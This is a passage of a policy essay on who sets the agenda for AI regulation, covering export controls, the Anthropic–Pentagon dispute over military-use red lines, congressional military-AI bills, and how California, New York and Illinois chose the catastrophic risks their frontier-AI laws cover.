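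The warnings haven't secured much protection against catastrophe either, so companies can apparently decide what people discuss without making anyone safer. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, suspects that all the talk weakens the public's desire for action. He shares the companies' stated priorities, as he fears engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

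### Economic interests in weapons controls

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that economic interests have also distorted US controls on AI weapons. The "mirage" is the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Officials worried about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but never settled what would count as turning AI into a weapon. They regulated computing power because they could count chips and inspect shipments. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, cited CBRN and cyber risks but set its threshold at 10^26 training operations.

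Gupta and Reddie argue that without a clear definition of the harm, officials could loosen the controls without showing that this was safe. During 2025, a policy meant to prevent weapons became a negotiation over trade and industrial advantage. In January, the Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement.

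Armed forces can do a great deal with small systems that these controls barely affect. Ukraine's military uses models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Researchers have identified a Chinese dataset for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule aimed at the largest models would cover neither Ukraine's models nor software trained on that dataset.

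Officials gave economic reasons for withdrawing the framework, which supports this account, but they also gave diplomatic ones. Looser chip export rules most directly benefit chipmakers, whose interests may differ from those of frontier model developers. Gupta and Reddie criticise thresholds based on computing power, so their evidence can't show that developers chose which dangers the law should cover.

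The alternative they propose, though, is to test AI systems for three kinds of dangerous capability: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and military functions such as recognising targets. Even these critics of industry influence keep two of the main dangers on the developers' list, which makes it less likely that companies simply invented those dangers to suit themselves.

The third kind of capability weakens the defence that the short list includes only dangers a laboratory can test for. Gupta and Reddie suggest measuring how well a system recognises targets when its sensors deteriorate or an enemy interferes with it. Such a test wouldn't predict every mistake in a real war, just as a biological weapons test can't predict every attack.

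### What competing companies agree on

Developers disagree so much that it can be hard to identify a common agenda. On 28 July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would guard against rule by a few companies and governments. The same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Carvão, a Harvard fellow who studied positions on the US AI Action Plan, found that companies broadly favoured American leadership and light regulation but were "far from monolithic".

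Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five developers:

| Company | Before a model's release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block them | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the government's main tester; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits under every state law |
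| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A regulator licenses models for release and data centres for training | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review; companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

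These are serious differences. Under Anthropic's plan, a government agency could stop a dangerous model, while Zuckerberg thinks that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead.

But all five plans focus on the developer, its models and what it gives a supervising body. This suits dangers that experts can find by examining a model, but not harms that depend on how a bank, a welfare office or an army uses it. Companies can therefore argue over who should inspect a model while agreeing that inspecting models is the main task. The comparison also mentions no way for someone harmed by AI to get compensation.

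These omissions may partly reflect what Pielemeier and colleagues chose to compare, and the companies may have addressed other harms elsewhere. Google and OpenAI both propose covering additional risks, and OpenAI would let states lead on child safety, energy and education. The companies' common ground is therefore broader than three or four catastrophic risks. Pielemeier and colleagues think the most urgent need is governance that includes more people, is based on human rights and makes clear who is liable.

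By July 2026, the heads of three of the biggest rivals, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also moved closer together, publishing similar diagnoses and remedies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Legislators who hear the same concerns from three competitors may reasonably take them more seriously, but they can't learn from that agreement what all three have missed.

### Sincere priorities

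Some critics think the companies are acting in bad faith. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) considers whether Anthropic's draft bill reflects genuine fears, but concludes that it doesn't and calls the bill "remarkably self-serving". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks AI companies are using safety to attract investors before they go public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the costs and startups can't.

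Sacks's charge fits some proposals better than others. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few startups would meet those thresholds. When Wei and colleagues asked about capture, only three interviewees discussed efforts to use AI policy against competitors, and most worried that industry would get weak rules or none.

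Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's warnings are sincere. In September 2025, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* described the company as basically opposed to regulation beyond transparency. By the following June, it was asking for the government to have the power to block its models, and Amodei explained that the risks had become clear. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks, presumably to its own disadvantage. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since a company can believe its warnings and still profit from them.

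The more important claim is that developers' priorities can crowd out other concerns even when everyone involved means well. For example, a company that fears pandemics and cyberattacks might hire biologists and security engineers to develop tests for those dangers. When a legislator with a small staff asks the company what a law should require, these experts would describe the tests they know. The resulting law may not protect civilians in a war zone or people whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan, because the experts have spent years trying to protect people from other dangers.

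*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which policymakers recognise their ignorance and turn to companies that have expertise and a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. That is a looser use of the term than Carpenter and Moss's, which requires intent.

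This explanation is plausible, and there is evidence for most of its steps. The last step, that company priorities crowded out other harms, is the weakest. To show this, critics would need evidence, beyond the absence of those harms from the final text, that legislators would otherwise have covered them in the same law or given them more time and staff.

If companies are misleading legislators, requiring them to disclose their meetings and payments could expose it. But if they are sincere, disclosure would show experts giving honest advice, and the same people would still be missing from the conversation. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may come before a proposal exists, because people then decide what the draft will look like.

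## The case that governments, not companies, should limit military use

People who agree that AI companies shouldn't decide which dangers count may still want armed forces to face fewer restrictions. On this third view, governments should set the limits on military use.

Supporters disagree about which part of government should set the limits. The Pentagon's leaders hold that the armed forces may use a model they have bought for any lawful purpose. Others, including Harvard law student David Gantt and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, want Congress to write new limits because they think a contract between a company and a government department is a poor place for them. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's model, tested both positions.

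### Any lawful use

Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 9 January for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

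Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, set up a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and told staff to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) explained that, under the new contract language, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, rather than a special, higher one.

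A serious argument for letting governments set these limits is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not Anthropic's board. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what the plan requires. Hegseth put the point more harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

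But a clause that permits every lawful use protects people only where the law already does. Bulk analysis of purchased personal data, for example, remains legal. Pentagon lawyers also make many of the first judgments about what is lawful, often for operations that outsiders know nothing about.

### How the dispute unfolded

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy that Anthropic had adapted for government. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two it kept barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

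Relations worsened in early 2026, after the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth then threatened that if Anthropic kept its red lines, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI revealed a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, as Gates (2026) recounts in *Legal Report*.

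OpenAI's deal makes the Pentagon's complaint harder to understand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. He said the Pentagon agreed with these principles and already reflected them in law and policy. If that is right, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a company claiming the right to set them. But a contract that only repeats current policy may protect people less if the policy changes.

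On 4 March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The label keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, and officials had previously used it for foreign firms such as Huawei. Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to challenge one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

### Two courts and two statutes

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had in effect barred the company from government work without a prior hearing. She also found that the government had stretched a statute about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems to cover a supplier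 that was stubborn about contract terms.

The Pentagon's technical case rested on a four-page memorandum, which assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after the military had deployed them. The government later abandoned that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute it applied covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this was manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that Anthropic may well have had "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on the company's actions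 rather than its motives.

Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and applied in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) similarly concludes that the majority's reasoning could apply to a software company that merely sends out updates.

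The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The Washington majority noted that the Pentagon had continued to do business with Anthropic in the years before the dispute despite the company's public advocacy of AI safety, and concluded that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term, rather than its public statements, had caused the ban.

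The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' military work, though other agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

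In the California case, the government had until 26 October to appeal against Lin's final judgment. Its earlier appeal, against her March order, went on hold in April until the Washington case ends.

Neither court decided who should limit military AI. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, so it could have ended the contract and bought a model without Anthropic's red lines. The litigation concerns what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

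### The Pentagon's own rule

If companies set no limits on autonomous weapons, much depends on the Pentagon's policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a review of autonomous weapons.

The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that no one has clearly defined "appropriate" either. A commander who decides when to switch on a missile-defence system, and then lets it fire by itself, has arguably exercised enough judgment. This is much less clear for a commander who launches a drone that searches a town for people to attack.

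The government can also change the directive without asking Congress. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policies.

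The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says a new chapter envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and raises the possibility that future wars will require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

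Both accounts could be true, since the chapter is about the future. But the Pentagon has not released the doctrine, so voters can't easily judge it. That is a problem for anyone who defends the Pentagon's version by arguing that voters can hold the government to account.

### What the red lines would forbid

Anthropic's red lines may have restricted the military less than the dispute suggests. Benjamin Wittes, editor of the legal publication Lawfare, supported the company's lawsuit and was glad it had tried to draw lines at all. But in *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) argued that their meaning was unclear and that one of them might not forbid anything the military was doing.

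Lethal autonomous weapons have no agreed international definition. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He objected to them because current models are too unreliable, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve them. Wittes thought the military had no such weapons in use and doubted that they would pass a legal review, which would make the disagreement largely hypothetical.

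The Pentagon's statement that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself supports Wittes on this point. But the new targeting doctrine suggests the disagreement may not stay hypothetical. Even then, the line would not cover software that recommends targets to a person who approves them.

Wittes considered Anthropic's line against mass surveillance a bigger problem, because the Pentagon probably did want to do things that the line prohibited. "Mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon and checking their faces against pictures of known terrorists is mass surveillance, and it is legal. Targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be clearly illegal. If Anthropic meant to prohibit only illegal surveillance, its line would add nothing to the Pentagon's promise of lawful use. It must therefore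 have meant to prohibit some legal surveillance, but it had not said which kinds.

Wittes suggested prohibiting the covert collection of bulk data on large numbers of Americans for intelligence purposes without a warrant or other legal process. The ban would cover satellite images and medical records as well as communications. Wittes would still let Claude analyse data the government had already acquired by other means. This line would be clearer, but it would allow bulk analysis of purchased data, which Amodei wants Congress to restrict.

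Unclear terms make it harder for a company to enforce its limits and for the public to know what those limits protect, but they are not a reason to leave the Pentagon unrestricted. A legislature would face the same problems of definition, but it would have to work through them in a published text.

### Why a contract is a poor substitute for a law

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both red lines and calls the supply-chain designation a brazen abuse of power. But Gantt objects that Anthropic was deciding, on behalf of almost 350 million Americans, what their military could do with an important technology. The public can't vote out Anthropic's leaders, who might not share the public's values. Gantt calls this "reverse regulation" because a private company was regulating the government.

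Contract terms are also easy to change. A new chief executive or board could quietly revise them, and Anthropic has already weakened the safety policy that governs its own models. Its plans to go public could make an expensive principle harder to keep. Anthropic did hold to its two red lines at considerable cost, which counts against this concern. But by its own account, it had already given up all its other restrictions on the Pentagon during negotiations.

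Limits set by companies are also hard to enforce. Anthropic almost certainly can't monitor some of the classified systems that Claude runs on, and courts would be very reluctant to stop a president from using AI in a military operation. A company that distrusts the government might therefore have to rely on the government's good faith.

Gantt's most important argument is that limits set by companies make limits set by law less likely. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, with no hearing or vote, and people who wanted protection from surveillance would have had less reason to demand a law. Gantt contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and public anger helped produce the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

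Later events fit part of this argument. Claude operated under Anthropic's restrictions for almost a year without much public attention, and legislators introduced a wave of bills after the company fell out with the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* links some of them to the dispute. But these events also count against Gantt's claim that the red lines were a substitute for legislation rather than a step towards it. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use" in September 2025, legislators would have had no public dispute to respond to.

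Companies can also keep limits in their contracts while Congress works on a law. Gantt replies that a false sense of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. That depends on whether Congress would act once the lack of protection was obvious.

### The bills before Congress

By July 2026, senators had introduced at least six bills on military AI, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares:

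| Bill | Senators | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans AI from nuclear launch decisions, domestic surveillance and lethal force without appropriate human judgment; the defence secretary could waive the last ban |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with a realistic civilian presence |
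| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Oversight, audits and bans on particularly dangerous uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Weapons designed for human supervision; records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects military personnel |

Representatives Beyer and Barrett proposed a bipartisan bill to put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

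The best chance of enacting any of this is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, and Republicans accepted a text based largely on the Coons and Reed bill. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the Pentagon keep records of how targets are selected. The text contains the same three bans as Slotkin's bill, without the waiver.

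These are real limits, but the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee assigned a testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House passed its own, weaker version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. One section would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software that recommends or influences decisions about the use of force. That would cover decision-support systems, which most of the Senate proposals barely address.

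None of this is law yet. On 14 July, the Senate failed to get the 60 votes it needed to take up its bill, after Democrats withheld support to protest the war with Iran. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Reed, who co-wrote the text that the Senate provisions draw on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

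A law might not settle the matter either. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has denied that Congress can limit its power in some areas and has refused to follow some directions in last year's defence act. Congress would then have to withhold money, hold hearings or impeach officials. A law is harder to change than a contract or a directive, but its protection also depends partly on whether the government obeys it.

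### Who takes part

Company executives, Pentagon officials and their lawyers negotiate a contract for a military AI model. The soldiers who will use the model and the civilians who live where they fight are not parties to the contract. Both groups may benefit from a term the company insists on, but they can't demand one and may not find out if the company gives it up.

The lawsuits involved much the same people. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a mainly financial risk to Anthropic against the Pentagon's need to buy technology during a war. Nobody had to show whether the red lines made soldiers or civilians safer.

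Operators have a small part in the Pentagon's version. Hegseth's memorandum calls for giving them AI tools and gathering their feedback within days. This feedback could reveal that a tool is slow or unreliable, but it does not give operators a say in which uses the department should forbid. An officer who thinks a system leaves too little time to question its suggestions would raise this concern with a department that ranks AI projects by speed and impact.

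Congress hears from more people than companies do. Faith leaders called for meaningful human control over AI weapons in April, and campaign groups have pressed for limits in the defence bill. In a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The alternative was to leave those decisions entirely to AI, so the result shows little about how much human judgment people want.

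Companies also have considerable influence in Congress. Dozens of AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026). Setting limits on military use by statute rather than by contract would not remove the industry's influence, but opponents could contest the text and follow the vote.

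American soldiers can at least vote for the people who write these laws, and the Kelly and Cotton bill would make the Pentagon study what AI does to their skills and judgment. Civilians in Iran or Venezuela cannot vote in US elections, and the proposed surveillance bans protect only people inside the United States. None of the Senate bills would systematically require the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it, or to investigate when a strike that relied on one kills civilians.

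## Whether the laws took their lists of risks from the companies

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three laws cover much the same dangers as the AI companies' own safety policies. Critics take this as a sign that the legislatures followed the companies' choice of dangers. The most direct way to test that claim is to compare the dates and wording of the laws and policies.

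A law's list of risks may resemble a company's for several reasons. The legislature may have copied the company's list, both may have relied on the same researchers and officials, or each may have reached a similar list independently. Copying usually produces repeated phrases, and shared sources produce the same names in the footnotes. Independent agreement is harder to show, because most people who write about frontier AI have read one another's work.

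### Before the first framework

Anthropic issued the first version of its framework on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The dangers it addressed were already familiar. In 2022, researchers took an AI system built to design new drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In a classroom exercise at MIT, published in June 2023, students using chatbots took an hour to identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited both experiments in its analysis of SB 53.

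Governments were writing lists of risks in the same few months. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, for the ability to copy themselves, and for bias and discrimination. In September, Newsom ordered California's agencies to study how AI could threaten the state's critical infrastructure. President Biden's executive order in October covered CBRN and cyber risks, as well as models that evade human control. SB 1047 later used the order's computing threshold.

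By the end of 2023, companies, officials and researchers all had roughly the same dangers in mind, and we can't tell from the dates alone who persuaded whom. The July promises are especially hard to attribute to one side because the White House and the companies negotiated them together. In those promises, the biggest developers accepted a list of risks that included discrimination, although few of their frameworks mention it now.

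In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but each company could decide what those risks were. By then, the California Senate was already considering SB 1047, which had its own list of risks.

### The lists side by side

| Document | Dangers it names | How much harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks (from 2023) | Mostly CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy or loss of control | Each company decides |
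| Seoul commitments (2024) | Severe risks that each company identifies | Each company decides |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by an autonomous model; comparable threats to public safety | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; developers must also look for other risks, including to fundamental rights | No fixed number |
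| SB 53, July 2025 draft | CBRN weapons; conducting or assisting cyberattacks; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 as passed (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
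| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) | Closely follows California and New York | Closely follows California and New York |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Same as SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Same as SB 53 |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act (2026) | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | Same numbers as SB 53, and the danger must be imminent |

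The EU code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The row for Anthropic's draft gives the conditions under which the government could block a model.

The American documents resemble one another far more than they resemble any company's framework, and all those from after September 2025 use the same two numbers. This suggests that legislatures copied one another, so the important question is how California arrived at its definition.

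### How California chose its dangers

The definition began with SB 1047. An early version of the bill listed "hazardous capabilities", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised as weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits on its own. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* warned of weapons of mass destruction and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities".

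Non-profit groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill. In 2023 the center had organised a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Several hundred experts and the heads of major AI companies signed it. This is good evidence that the bill's concerns and the companies' concerns had a shared origin, because people who wanted the law and people who would have to obey it had already endorsed the same warning.

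OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though they agreed about the danger. Researchers were divided over the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, supported it, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that it would harm smaller developers. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with Li.

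The companies' opposition to SB 1047 makes it very unlikely that they drafted it. Their opposition is weaker evidence that the bill's list of risks didn't come from them, since a company can object to a bill's penalties and still agree with its list of risks.

After the veto, Li helped lead the group of academics that Newsom asked for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote the group's report. SB 53's findings list three examples of catastrophic risk: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The same three appear together in the group's report, which drew on the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio led, so this part of the law can be traced back to scientists.

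The bill's sponsors were again non-profits: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour and civil-society groups supported it, as did Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it.

The Assembly committee also gave a reason for each danger on the list. The academics had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already allowed. The committee argued that a search engine could direct someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a pathogen. It also argued that a large cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist.

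This reasoning explains why the laws list some dangers but not why they omit others. Sexual deepfakes easily pass the test of marginal risk, because making a convincing one used to take skill and now takes almost none. The laws leave them out because a single incident must kill or injure dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property to count.

Legislators knew about such harms, since the committee's analysis listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the effects that AI had already had. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, leaving these out was a decision rather than a nondecision, so people who object to it know to take their complaint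 to the legislature.

Military AI fits the idea of a nondecision better. According to a footnote in the committee's analysis, the *International AI Safety Report* did not address autonomous weapons because they are typically narrow systems built for that one purpose. The scientists' reason was sensible, but the account of AI's dangers that legislators took from the report therefore left out weapons from the start.

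### What changed between July and September 2025

SB 53's definition changed during the bill's last two months. The July draft, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final version covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker no longer falls under that heading. Nearly every company framework lists cyberattacks, and Anthropic's proposals cover offensive cyber operations generally. It would be odd for legislators working from company lists to drop assistance with cyberattacks.

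The number of victims fell from 100 to 50, which made the law broader. Most of the other changes made it narrower. Besides dropping outside audits, the committee reports, legislators made these changes in response to opponents' concerns:

- The strictest duties now apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that employees kept.
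- Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and instead send summaries to a state office in confidence.

Opponents therefore had a large effect on what the law requires and a smaller one on which dangers it covers. The one exception is a concession on the same list that exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which matters a good deal for people left out of the agenda. The committee did not identify who asked for this exemption, and it may not have been AI companies. Still, it is the clearest sign in California's records that pressure from opponents helped decide what the law leaves out.

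### The part California did borrow

California openly took a practice, rather than a list of risks, from the companies. They had invented safety frameworks, and the legislature made them a duty. One of SB 53's findings, in the copy of the law kept by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the major developers with voluntarily making safety frameworks an "industry best practice". It adds that not all developers report enough, so the state needs to make reporting compulsory.

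Suppose a large developer has built a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches that danger. The developer decides which capability would be worrying, which test to run, what result would count as a warning, and which safeguards would follow. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no standard for their work. When it releases the model, it publishes a summary of its results.

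The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Assembly committee accurately wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

Under this arrangement, a company that promises to run twenty demanding tests can break the law by skipping one, while a company that promises three easy tests can comply easily. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to prevent companies from promising too little, because researchers and customers can compare them and embarrass the company with the weakest. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Frameworks must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, so companies' duties could become more demanding if governments wrote good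 standards.

However, a company can't use its framework to drop a danger that the law lists. A developer that thinks loss of control is science fiction still has to explain how it assesses and manages that risk. Formally, the state sets the list and companies choose the tests, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that companies choose the dangers. In practice, the tests matter at least as much as the list, because they determine how closely a company examines each listed danger.

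SB 1047 would have left companies much of the same freedom. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, advertised in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that "companies get to write their own protocols". But SB 1047 would also have set up a state board to issue guidance and auditing standards, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 still lets companies write their own plans, but it dropped the rules that might have held those plans to a standard.

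The list of risks may be hard to revise. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but the law doesn't mention civil society or people harmed by AI.

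### New York and Illinois

New York is the clearest case of copying. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but an amending bill repealed the new article and replaced it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the three exemptions. It also repeats California's finding about the companies' frameworks with only a few words changed.

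MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version, which replaced New York's original bill, left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. The state kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

New York's drafters made some useful changes to the text they borrowed. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also created an office within its financial regulator to run the law. From 2028, the office can use its annual report to recommend updates to any part of the article, presumably including the list of risks.

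Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states use the "same core regulatory template", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law is modelled in significant part on the other two. The law's outside audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will make it harder for companies to neglect the dangers listed in the law, but they don't add any dangers to that list.

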